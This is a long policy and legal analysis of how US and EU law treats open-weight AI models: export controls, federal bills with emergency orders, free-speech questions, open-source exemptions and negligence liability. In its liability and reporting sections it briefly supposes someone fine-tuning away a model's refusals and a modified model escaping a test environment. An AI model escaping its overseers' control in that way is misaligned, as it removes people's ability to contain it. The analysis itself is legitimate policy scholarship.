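In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. King & Spalding notes that the rule exempted all open-weight models, as well as closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Exporting A's model, trained with 2×10^26 operations, would have required a licence only until A published the weights. The bureau reasoned that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

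The bureau can narrow the exclusion for published material. Since 2020, it has kept control over certain files that a machine can use to make a gun, even when they are posted online. It could write a similar exception for dangerous model weights, but a developer could challenge it on free-speech grounds. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

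The June letter to Anthropic relied on another power, which Harvard Law Review describes as the bureau's ability to inform a particular company that it needs a licence without first issuing a general rule. Lawyers disagree about whether a foreigner who sends a question to a model in an American data centre receives an "export", and Lawfare calls this "far from clear". With open weights, the user has the model itself, so that question matters less than whether the government acted before the weights were published.

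### Where a government can still intervene

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. The proposals and actions of 2026 suggest several places where a government could intervene.

| Point of control | What the government can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | Test the model, or order the developer to keep the weights private | It needs legal authority and a developer within its reach |
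| Chips and data centres | Refuse export licences and blacklist companies that divert chips | It slows future models but leaves existing ones available |
| Closed models | Act against companies that distil them on a large scale | Distillation is hard to detect and often legitimate |
| Hosting sites and cloud companies | Make them delete a model or refuse to run it | Other copies remain, including in other countries |
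| Business users | Forbid them to use a model | Criminals ignore the ban |

The Entity List mainly affects the second of these points. In November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, based in Singapore, and six other companies in Southeast Asia because of the risk that they would divert advanced chips. American suppliers now need a licence to send them anything the regulations cover, and the department will refuse applications by default, according to *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny that quotes the rule. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot* (2026) reports that limits on computing outside China could delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5 until 2027.

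The list restricts what people send to a company. If the department added Moonshot, Americans could still download Kimi K3, because downloading a file is not an export. An American volunteer could also publicly post a bug fix for the model, since published code is generally outside the rules, but sending Moonshot unpublished technical work might require a licence.

Stopping Americans from using the model would require a different law. The emergency powers that officials considered have an exception for "information or informational materials". Federal judges cited that exception in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, but no court has decided whether it covers model weights.

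Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* warns that a ban on downloadable weights could be nearly impossible to enforce. MacCarthy disagrees because most people get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on rented computers, and American law reaches those companies. Governments also ban guns and child sexual abuse images, even though some people break those laws. A ban would push a dangerous model underground, where ordinary companies would not use it.

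Both have a point, because they judge a ban by different standards. A ban would greatly reduce ordinary use and hinder criminals who must rent a powerful computer. It would do little against a well-funded group with its own servers, or anyone abroad. It would also take the model away from defenders, who comply with the law. Hugging Face, for example, could not have used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in. MacCarthy's narrower ban, on models that fail a safety test, is easier to justify than one based on a developer's nationality, but copies would still remain abroad. MacCarthy would address that by cooperating with China.

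### China's draft export controls

China may itself restrict the models. In a July speech, its leader, Xi Jinping, called for open source and sharing, but also for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that Beijing wanted both and had not decided how to balance them.

In October, China unexpectedly proposed new export controls, raising fears that it would cut off the open models that many foreign startups and research institutions depend on. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) describes the proposal as a sign that Beijing can cut off access if it chooses, although it is not doing so now.

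If China required permission for a first open release, its controls would go further than American ones, which generally stop applying once a developer publishes a model. A startup abroad that built its product on Qwen would keep the version it has but could be unable to get the next one.

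## Bills before the US Congress

Congress could replace the mix of state laws and voluntary federal review with one statute. The most developed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925 and shows that it was referred to two House committees. The bill began as the frontier-model part of a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which the same six members released in June.

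In September, Senate majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill. Reuters obtained its terms from aides and a lobbyist. The senators had published no text by 14 September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarises the Reuters report. In the House, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act in November and released a discussion draft on 2 December.

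| | FRONTIER Act | Senate bill, as reported in September | SAFE AI Act, as its sponsors describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations | Developers of the most advanced models | Frontier developers |
| Does release need permission or an audit? | No permission; yearly audits for large developers, and emergency orders | The government could block models it judged unsafe | An outside check, and an emergency power to stop dangerous models |
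| Who answers for modified versions? | Emergency orders extend to them, but bind few of the people who make them | No terms reported | Disputed |
| Do state laws survive? | Not on transparency, audits and incident reports | No | Yes, and states can go further |

### Who would have duties

The FRONTIER Act takes its definition of a frontier model from the state laws and, like them, has no exemption for open weights. It classifies developers by how much they and their affiliates earned in revenue and spent on AI over the previous three years. Large developers had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI, while very large developers had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI.

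Developer A, the company with $2 billion in annual revenue, has taken in about $6 billion over three years if its sales have been steady. It is a large developer if it has spent $1 billion on AI. To be a very large developer, it would need to have spent $10 billion, well over that total.

Developer B, the startup, has no duties because its model took only 3×10^25 operations to train. Suppose investors give B $2 billion and it spends most of that training a model with 2×10^26 operations. B, whose revenue is $20 million a year ($60 million over three years), would then become a large developer under the spending test. Under the state laws, it would remain a small developer until its revenue passed $500 million a year. The spending test therefore covers many well-funded startups that the state laws miss, and their open models can be as dangerous as anyone else's.

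The bill leaves Developer C, the volunteer who fine-tunes A's model, in the same uncertain position as the Illinois law does. Both omit the words in the California and New York laws that suggest C can ignore A's computation. But the bill defines a frontier developer as an "entity" without defining that word, so C could argue that an individual is not an entity.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If small models became dangerous, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

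The Senate negotiators wanted to cover models with the most advanced abilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have such models. A capability test could cover an efficient model that took little computation to train. It could also miss an open-weight model a few months behind the best closed ones, depending on how far below the frontier the senators set the threshold.

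### Reports and audits before release

The FRONTIER Act would let a developer publish a model's weights without anyone's approval. The developer would have to publish a transparency report before or with the weights, and follow a published safety framework. It would also have to register by paying a fee and filing its address, main owners and contact details. Registration is not a licence, because the bill gives the Under Secretary no grounds for refusing a registration.

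The bill includes the release of weights in its definition of a "substantial modification", a change in deployment that calls for a new risk assessment. If a developer sold access to a closed model in March and wanted to publish the weights in September, it would need a second transparency report. This is sensible because safeguards that were adequate in March may depend on the developer's control of the model.

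The federal government would also have more influence over frameworks than the states do. The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. These could include testing an open-weight model by fine-tuning it as an attacker would, which none of the state laws requires.

Every large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it had followed its framework. A very large developer would also have to hire a government-licensed organisation to assess, at least every six months, whether its framework was good enough. The assessor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This suits open weights better than a test of risk alone, because the assessor can count the help that defenders get from a model they can run privately. But many of those benefits reach the public years later and are hard to measure, so two competent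 assessors could disagree about the same release.

The assessor could recommend changes but not veto a release. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

The fines would be much heavier than those under the state laws. A developer that broke the reporting rules could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. If A published its transparency report 30 days late, it could owe up to $30 million.

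An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would make testing a condition of release. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy before putting them on the market. The text, in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), defines deployment to include "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system", so these developers could not release a model's weights before it was tested.

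### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act's strongest power lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer announces that it will publish a model's weights on 1 March, and the Secretary learns in late February that the model can help a novice make a biological weapon.

1. The Secretary serves a provisional order on A, which takes effect at once. A must first get a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the Secretary finds that there is no time.
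2. A has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most, unless a final order replaces it.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it as often as necessary, but needs a new finding each time.

A could ask a court to review the decision only after step 4 began. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

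The order is most useful before 1 March. Once the weights are public, the Secretary could stop A from distributing them but could not retrieve anyone else's copy. A must publish its transparency report no later than the weights, so the report may give officials no warning. The bill also requires large developers to report regularly on the risks of models they use internally, and officials might learn of a dangerous ability from those reports. A fixed notice period before publishing weights would be more dependable, but it would also delay harmless releases.

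The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. To repeat its June action against Anthropic on those grounds, the Commerce Department would have to follow these steps instead of sending a letter under export law. It might avoid them by citing another reason, such as espionage.

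Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published it on 16 October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. Four days after the leak, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would revise the bill.

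The Senate negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block releases, though a company could challenge a block in federal court. They had not agreed on how much power to give the government or who would run the tests.

### Responsibility for modified versions

An emergency order against A's model would also apply to any model made by changing its weights, including by fine-tuning it, compressing it or merging it with another model. The order would also cover later models trained largely on the outputs of A's model. Read alone, this clause seems to cover C.

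Under a separate clause, the order binds only A, A's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them. Court injunctions use almost the same wording, and judges have long held that it does not cover outsiders who act independently. In a 1930 case, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a court cannot enjoin "the world at large".

If C downloaded A's model last year and publishes a version without A's involvement, C is probably not acting in concert with A. Hugging Face is probably acting in concert with A if it hosts A's official page after learning of the order, but this is less clear if it hosts C's page. The Secretary could not easily solve this by serving a separate order on C, because only a frontier developer can receive one. The clause on modified versions would therefore mainly stop A from avoiding an order by slightly changing the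 model and releasing it under a new name.

The bill does not make A pay for harm that C's version causes, but A might have to report it. The reporting rule is broader than the states' because it counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. Like the state laws, the bill leaves unclear whose control counts. If C's version escaped from a test environment, A would have 72 hours after learning of the escape to decide whether it was an incident with one of A's own models. Because fines can reach $1 million a day, A's lawyers would probably advise it to report.

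The Hawley-Blumenthal bill puts more responsibility on the modifier because its definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system. C would therefore have to submit the new version for testing if removing the refusals counted as a substantial modification. The definition could also cover thousands of hobbyists who have no way to prepare for a government test.

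The Senate bill's effect on open-weight models depends largely on its duty of care. As reported, the bill would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A developer of open weights would have to meet such a duty before release, and a court could ask whether a careful designer would have expected someone to remove the model's refusals.

In March, Senator Marsha Blackburn proposed a draft bill that included a duty of care. According to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026), the draft would also end legal protections for sites that host what their users post. If those protections cover model files, which no court has settled, ending them would give a site like Hugging Face more reason to remove models that users upload.

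### The dispute over the SAFE AI Act

Critics say the draft SAFE AI Act would require federal permission to publish weights and would make developers liable for versions that others later fine-tune. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outlined the bill in November and, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service, published the text on 2 December. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) gives its full name as the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act. An unrelated Senate bill has the same short name; AIP's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026* (2026) describes it as a ban on certain models in federal agencies.

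In their November statement, the sponsors promise safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", but do not mention a licence to publish. An emergency power lets officials stop a particular release if they can show a danger, without requiring developers to get permission for every release. Maloy also said that companies should show they have "done their homework" before their systems are widely used, and that the bill would have outsiders check the work. If developers had to wait for the outsiders' approval, the critics would be right in practice, even if the bill did not use the word "licence".

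The statement does not settle the point about liability either. Civil penalties normally punish a developer for breaking its own duties. Whether A would answer for C's version depends on the wording of those duties:

- If A only has to test for foreseeable fine-tuning before release, it is responsible for its own tests and not for C's conduct.
- If A has to keep safeguards working on every copy, it breaks the law as soon as C removes them.
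- If the definition of A's model includes versions that others make, A's reporting and risk duties may continue for as long as people keep modifying it.

The critics' claim would be correct under the second wording and partly correct under the third. The first wording is close to what OpenAI and Meta already promise to do. The sponsors can still choose it, because a discussion draft can change before anyone introduces it, and Beyer asked experts to comment on the outline.

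### Which state laws would survive

The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support such an override. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had motivated her to back the bill. The July bill overrides less, but has no expiry date. States could no longer "adopt or enforce" laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reports.

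These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws, and the word "enforce" suggests that those laws would lose most of their effect. A state could argue that its duties are not "new" if they were in effect before Congress acted, and the bill does not say what "new" is measured against. The California and Illinois whistleblower protections would probably survive, since they concern how a company treats its employees.

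The bill's override of state law may leave more room for strict state laws than for mild ones. A state could not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. But SB 1047's central rule, a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, is not clearly a rule about transparency, audits or incident reports, so it might survive. The bill also preserves laws that apply to everyone, such as negligence law.

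It is also uncertain whether a state could regulate B's current model. The override refers to any "AI model", which would include B's. But it applies to "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a risk from a frontier model, and B's model is too small to be one. If courts gave more weight to "AI model", the federal duties would not cover B and states could not add their own, so nobody could require B to publish a safety framework.

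In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. Their letter does not mention open weights. The FRONTIER Act largely meets the request for audits and partly meets the request for standards, but it does not give states that freedom. The SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger protections, while the Senate draft would override state AI laws.

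A single national rule benefits a company that publishes its model weights more than it benefits a closed company, because the first company cannot keep its published weights out of a state whose law it dislikes.

### Are model weights speech?

Any law that stops people from publishing weights will face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The closest precedents are two cases from the 1990s about encryption, which the government then treated as a military technology.

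Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and officials said this required an export licence. In 1999, a federal appeals court in California ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The judges held that programmers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion without adequate review by a court. They stressed that they were not ruling on all software. The court later withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place. *Bernstein* is therefore influential but not binding.

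Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. In his case, another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It also held that the government can consider what code does when a computer runs it. The court did not decide whether the licence rule was lawful, because the government had since changed it.

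This reasoning fits weights poorly, because people can't read them as a musician reads a score and download them mainly to run them. In that respect, weights are more like a compiled program. But researchers study weights to learn how models work, and a developer that publishes them is sharing the results of research. Courts may also protect publication because it gives people a tool for producing speech. Vagle therefore seems right that the question is unsettled.

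Even if weights are speech, the government could regulate them. In 2001, an appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order was aimed at what the program did. Courts could uphold a rule based on a model's ability to help make weapons for the same reason, if it restricted no more speech than necessary, but they would almost certainly strike down a rule against models that express certain opinions.

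### Why a licence is harder to defend than a duty to disclose

A requirement to get a licence before publishing is a "prior restraint", because it blocks speech before any court has found it unlawful. American courts presume such restraints are invalid. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required three safeguards: any restraint before court review must be brief, the review must be prompt, and the censor must go to court and prove its case.

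A duty to disclose lets the developer publish whatever it likes if it adds some information. Courts often uphold duties to give customers plain facts about a product, such as a model's release date or test scores, but are more suspicious of duties to state opinions. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. A developer could cite that decision to challenge a duty to say how dangerous it thinks its model is, though a test result is much closer to a fact than a definition of hate speech is.

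The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act do better than the encryption rules on some of these points. Officials have to give written reasons for the orders and justify them at a hearing, and the orders expire. But the Commerce Department, not a court, holds the hearing, and a provisional order can last 45 days before a judge reviews it. In 1971, the Supreme Court decided the dispute over the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, 15 days after the first court order. Once an order under the Act is final, A has to sue and show that it is unreasonable or unlawful, which reverses the third *Freedman* safeguard.

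The bill does let developers argue in court at any time that the section itself is unconstitutional. Congress could make the orders safer by requiring the Secretary to seek a judge's confirmation of each one within a few days and to bear the burden of proof. This would do little harm in a real emergency, since the weights could stay private until the judge ruled.

Courts have allowed a prior restraint to prevent a catastrophe. In 1979, a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. An order against sharing weights that had already spread would have the same weakness, and a judge might ask why one party should be barred from sharing them when others already have copies.

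### Safe harbours

The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, has proposed a safe harbour that would protect developers from liability if they meet set conditions. The FRONTIER Act contains a safe harbour, but only for the licensed organisations that assess very large developers. Nobody could sue these organisations over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that killed or seriously injured someone. The developer would get no such protection, even if it had followed every recommendation.

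A safe harbour for open-weight developers could, for example, require them to fine-tune a model as an attacker would, publish the results and wait a fixed time before release. Developers would then know in advance what they had to do, which they cannot know under a general duty of care. Congress would have to override some state law, because most liability law is state law. The safe harbour could also prevent people harmed by a version that someone else had modified from suing the only defendant with enough money to compensate them. Its conditions could become outdated within months, as the tests of gpt-oss did. Developers would have a reason to keep their tests current if the safe harbour covered only the dangers they had tested for.

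## Contributors, volunteer projects and liability for misuse

The frontier laws impose duties on whoever trains a very large model. Developer C, who only fine-tuned A's model, is probably outside them, and a volunteer who fixes a bug in a library that runs the model has trained nothing. But general liability law can apply to anyone, and lawmakers sometimes write laws so broadly that they accidentally cover contributors like these. A well-documented recent example is a California law about children's ages, which was written for operating systems, not AI models.

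### California's age law and volunteer software

Governor Newsom signed the Digital Age Assurance Act (California Legislature, *AB-1043 Age verification signals*, 2025) in October 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Operating system providers must ask for the age or birth date of a device's user when someone sets up an account, then send apps a signal that puts the user in one of four age brackets. An app's developer must request the signal when someone downloads and launches the app.

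These duties suit Windows or Apple's iOS, where one company runs the accounts and controls the software. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) points out that they suit Linux badly. Small teams, nonprofits and volunteers maintain many versions of this free operating system, and some versions have no central user accounts.

The problem came from two definitions that were broad enough to cover volunteers. An operating system provider was anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls" the software, and a developer was anyone who "owns, maintains, or controls" an application. Doing any one of these things was enough. A volunteer who writes part of Linux "develops" an operating system, but can't add an age screen to versions that other people publish. Someone who looks after a small library arguably "maintains" an application. If the definitions had used only "controls", most volunteers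 would have been outside the law.

The Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation, so a project with 1,000 child users in California could owe $2.5 million. In May 2026, four open-source organisations warned that such rules could shut down smaller projects, because only large vendors would have the resources to comply (Open Source Initiative, *Open Source Organizations Weigh in on Age Attestation*, 2026).

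Newsom signed a revision, AB 1856, on 10 September 2026. The final text (GovBuddy, *AB 1856*, 2026) makes four changes that matter to volunteers.

| Provision | 2025 law | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system provider | Anyone who develops, licenses or controls the software | Excludes anyone who distributes "an operating system or application" that recipients may copy, redistribute and modify |
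| Developer | Anyone who owns, maintains or controls an application | Someone who owns an application in an app store, or maintains or controls its hosting there |
| Application | Any application that users can run on a general-purpose computer | Excludes components that nobody offers to consumers as stand-alone applications through an app store |
| Duty to ask for the user's age | Every operating system provider | Only if the system has an account setup feature |

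The first change protects Linux distributions, and the next two protect most people who only write or maintain code. But the exemption for operating systems is loosely worded. It exempts a person or company that distributes an open operating system or application, but does not require that software to be the system the law would otherwise regulate. Novaknown's *California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) notes that Microsoft and Google could try to use the exemption, and that neither a court nor the Attorney General had settled the question. A court could prevent that by reading the exemption as covering only the open software itself.

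EFF, a digital rights group, found two further gaps. It is unclear what happens when a company builds an open-source operating system into a commercial product, and whether the exemption helps people who make open-source applications, because the exemption appears only in the definition of an operating system provider. If Developer B, the startup, offers a free chat app in an app store along with its open-weight model, it probably has to request the age signal, however permissive its licence. The weights alone are probably not an "application", since they can't run without other software.

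### Colorado's broader exemption

In June 2026, Colorado passed a similar law that takes effect in July 2028. It's FOSS's *A Linux Hardware Maker is Convincing Colorado to Leave Open Source Alone* describes how Carl Richell, who runs a company that sells Linux computers, worked with one of the bill's sponsors on the exemption.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-051* also defines a developer broadly, as someone who "writes, creates, maintains, or controls" a covered application. But it exempts open-source providers and developers from the whole act, so B's chat app would be exempt if B allowed people to copy, change and share it. It also excludes code repositories such as GitHub from its definition of an app store. California has no such exclusion, and GitHub distributes many finished programs.

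Colorado adds a condition that the provider must not restrict people from installing modified versions. A phone company therefore can't get the exemption for an operating system by publishing the source code if it locks its phones to the official version. But the exemption still refers to a company that distributes "an operating system or application", so a large company with one fully open app could try the same argument as in California.

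Slater concludes that legal duties should match what each party knows and controls. For open weights, this principle would excuse Developer A from monitoring C's copy, but not from testing the model before release, when A still has full control.

GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs objected to draft amendments to California's AI Transparency Act that would have required developers to revoke the licences of users who failed to meet certain obligations. Open-source licences are meant to be irrevocable, because people who build on a program need to know that they can keep using it. The coalition proposed that developers instead describe good practice in the model's documentation, and noted that the act already covers people who modify and deploy AI systems.

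### Open-source stewards in the EU

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for software and connected devices. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Unlike California's first attempt, the act distinguishes among the people who work on open-source software.

- A contributor who supplies code to a project that someone else is responsible for has no duties.
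- An individual who publishes free software without making money from it has no duties either.
- An open-source steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. It has a few light duties.
- A manufacturer supplies software commercially and has the full set of duties.

According to the European Commission, a steward must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws and severe incidents, but it cannot be fined for violations. An individual can't be a steward, because the category covers only legal persons such as companies and foundations.

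In July 2026, the Commission explained that responsibility for a project lies with whoever publishes the software and has primary control over its development and releases, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The law firm Linklaters noted of an earlier draft that "commit rights", the technical permission to change a project's code directly, do not create responsibility on their own.

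A volunteer who fixes a bug in vLLM therefore has no duties under the act. A company that sells a product containing vLLM must check that the library is safe enough to use. If the company finds a flaw, it must inform the maintainers and, where appropriate, share its fix with them.

It is less clear how the act applies to weights. The act defines free software as software whose source code is openly shared, but weights are not source code, and many developers withhold their training code. The Commission may publish guidance on how the act fits with the AI Act.

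### When free software becomes commercial

Much depends on whether someone supplies software "in the course of a commercial activity". Charging for the software plainly counts, as does requiring personal data for purposes such as advertising. Other ways of funding a project are harder to classify.

| Source of money | Usually not commercial | Possibly commercial |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | A donation link, even if it brings in more than the project costs | People must donate to get the software or important features |
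| Support | Customers can buy help separately if they want it | The developer charges more for support than it costs |
| Paid hosting | The free version stands alone | The developer uses the free version to sell its hosted service |
| Employer-funded work | A company pays staff to improve someone else's free project | The company controls the project and makes money from it |

The act and the Commission's guidance are in tension on the first two rows. The act's introduction lists donations that exceed a project's costs, and support priced above cost, as possible signs of commercial activity. The guidance is more favorable to developers on both points, but it isn't binding, and a court could give more weight to the act.

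Open-weight developers commonly earn money from paid hosting. Suppose B gives away its software and also sells access to a copy on its own servers. The free version might count as commercial because it brings customers to the paid service. But the guidance also treats a free "community version" as non-commercial when a company sells a nearly identical version, which leaves the company with only a steward's duties. B could plausibly argue that its free release falls in that category.

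Employer-funded work is easier to classify because, under the act, the way development is funded doesn't matter. If a cloud company pays an engineer to improve vLLM, the engineer is still a contributor. The company has duties for the products it sells, and it may also have duties as a steward if it keeps the project going.

The AI Act and the EU's product liability rules also refer to commercial activity, but this guidance interprets only the Cyber Resilience Act. The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product law, says that occasional supplies by hobbyists should not normally count as commercial. That would help C, although someone who uploads new models every week is less clearly an occasional supplier.

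### Strict liability for software in the EU

The rules described so far concern fines and official orders. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless, which is called strict liability. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so courts have not yet applied it to model weights.

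The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so it probably doesn't cover C's free upload. If a startup builds C's model into a medical app and sells the app, a patient can claim against the startup, but not against C, for a defect in the model.

A is in a weaker position because it may give away weights to attract customers to its cloud service, which a court could find commercial. A could not use its licence to avoid liability, because the directive prevents manufacturers from excluding injured people's claims by contract.

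The claimant would still have to show that the model was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. That is fairly straightforward if a medical model recommends a fatal dose, but much harder if a criminal removes a model's refusals and uses it to attack a hospital, because the model may have worked as designed.

### Academics who publish models

Wernick and Meding warn that the AI Act's research exemption might not cover published models, because Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research but does not mention placing them on the market. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, or using it oneself. "Placing on the market" means making it available in the EU for the first time.

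Wernick and Meding argue that, on this reading, a university can build a model and give it to a research partner, but the exemption does not cover a public upload. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so its protection also ends with the upload. Even laboratory work may lose the first exemption if a partner company wants to use the results in a product, because research must be the "sole purpose".

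Wernick and Meding also consider whether publication is part of research. They cite a dictionary that defines research as systematic investigation, which might not include uploading the results. This argument is weak because other scientists often need the model to check a paper's findings. Their argument from the wording of Article 2(6) is stronger.

A model is placed on the market only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. A university that uploads weights with a paper and sells nothing has a good case that it did not place the model on the market. A laboratory that publishes a working demonstration with a company partner faces more legal risk, especially if the system is high-risk. Sharing the model only with named collaborators would be legally safer, but fewer people could reproduce the results.

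### Negligence and a stranger's crime

In the United States, most liability for accidents and injuries comes from state law that judges have developed case by case. SB 1047 would have added specific duties for developers whose models others modify, and some bills in Congress might still do so. For now, an injured person has to rely on the general rules.

Suppose C removes the refusals from A's model, and a criminal uses C's version to shut down a hospital's network. A patient dies. To win a negligence claim against A, the patient's family would have to prove that A owed the patient a duty of care, that A failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the death, and that the family suffered a loss the law compensates.

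People generally have no duty to protect strangers from criminals, but they must take reasonable care when their own conduct creates a risk of physical harm. A would argue that the family is blaming it for failing to control C and the criminal. The family would reply that A created the risk by releasing the weights. No American court has decided which description fits an open-weight release.

Judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A person is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

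B < P × L.

Suppose a $5 million test would reduce the chance of a $10 billion attack by one in a thousand. The test would prevent an expected loss of $10 million, so skipping it would be careless. The formula is harder to use if A ran the test and found a danger. The precaution would then be to keep the weights private, and its burden would include everything defenders, researchers and businesses would lose without them.

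A's best defence is that the criminal's decision broke the chain of causation. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the company that had allegedly made the fertiliser in the bomb. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected the claim because the company could not have foreseen the attack. In 1999, another appeals court also rejected a claim over the first World Trade Center bombing, even though the claimant argued that the manufacturers could have made their fertiliser harder to detonate.

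A criminal's later act doesn't always excuse a company from liability. In 2003, a federal judge let families of victims of the September 11 attacks pursue claims that Boeing had designed cockpit doors that were too easy to force open. A hijacker breaking in was the danger that a secure door was meant to prevent.

The family has better evidence of foreseeability against A than the bombing victims had against the fertiliser companies. A's safety framework probably lists cyberattacks as a danger, and A's tests may show how easily people can remove the refusals. Nobel and colleagues worry that developers have a reason to keep their tests secret, because claimants can use such records as evidence. But A could use the same records to show that it took care, and state laws already require large developers to publish some of this information.

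The family also has to show that the attack would not have happened without A's carelessness. If the criminal could have done the same with a competitor's open model, A may avoid liability. This is the marginal risk argument applied to liability. The family might not even be able to prove which model the criminal used.

The hospital itself could find it harder to recover lost income, because courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. Nobel and colleagues identify this rule as an important protection for developers.

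Nobel and colleagues also note that a developer can argue it gave up control when it released the weights, and can't be blamed for failing to provide safeguards that nobody can remove. This creates a strange incentive, because the least reversible kind of release may carry the least legal risk. But the developer chose to give up control, which weakens the argument, because a court could find that the release itself was careless.

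### Whether weights are a product

American law also imposes strict liability for defective products, but courts must first decide whether something is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a book about mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software might also qualify.

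Weights used to control a machine are more like the charts, and weights used to give advice are more like the book. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide to proceed, but only to the extent that they concerned the app's design and not the ideas expressed in it. Character.AI ran its own app, however, and no court has decided whether weights that anyone can download are a product.

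Strict liability also applies only to people in the business of selling or distributing products. This should protect C, who is a volunteer. Strict liability might still apply to A, even though A charges nothing, because courts can treat goods given away to promote a business as if they were sold.

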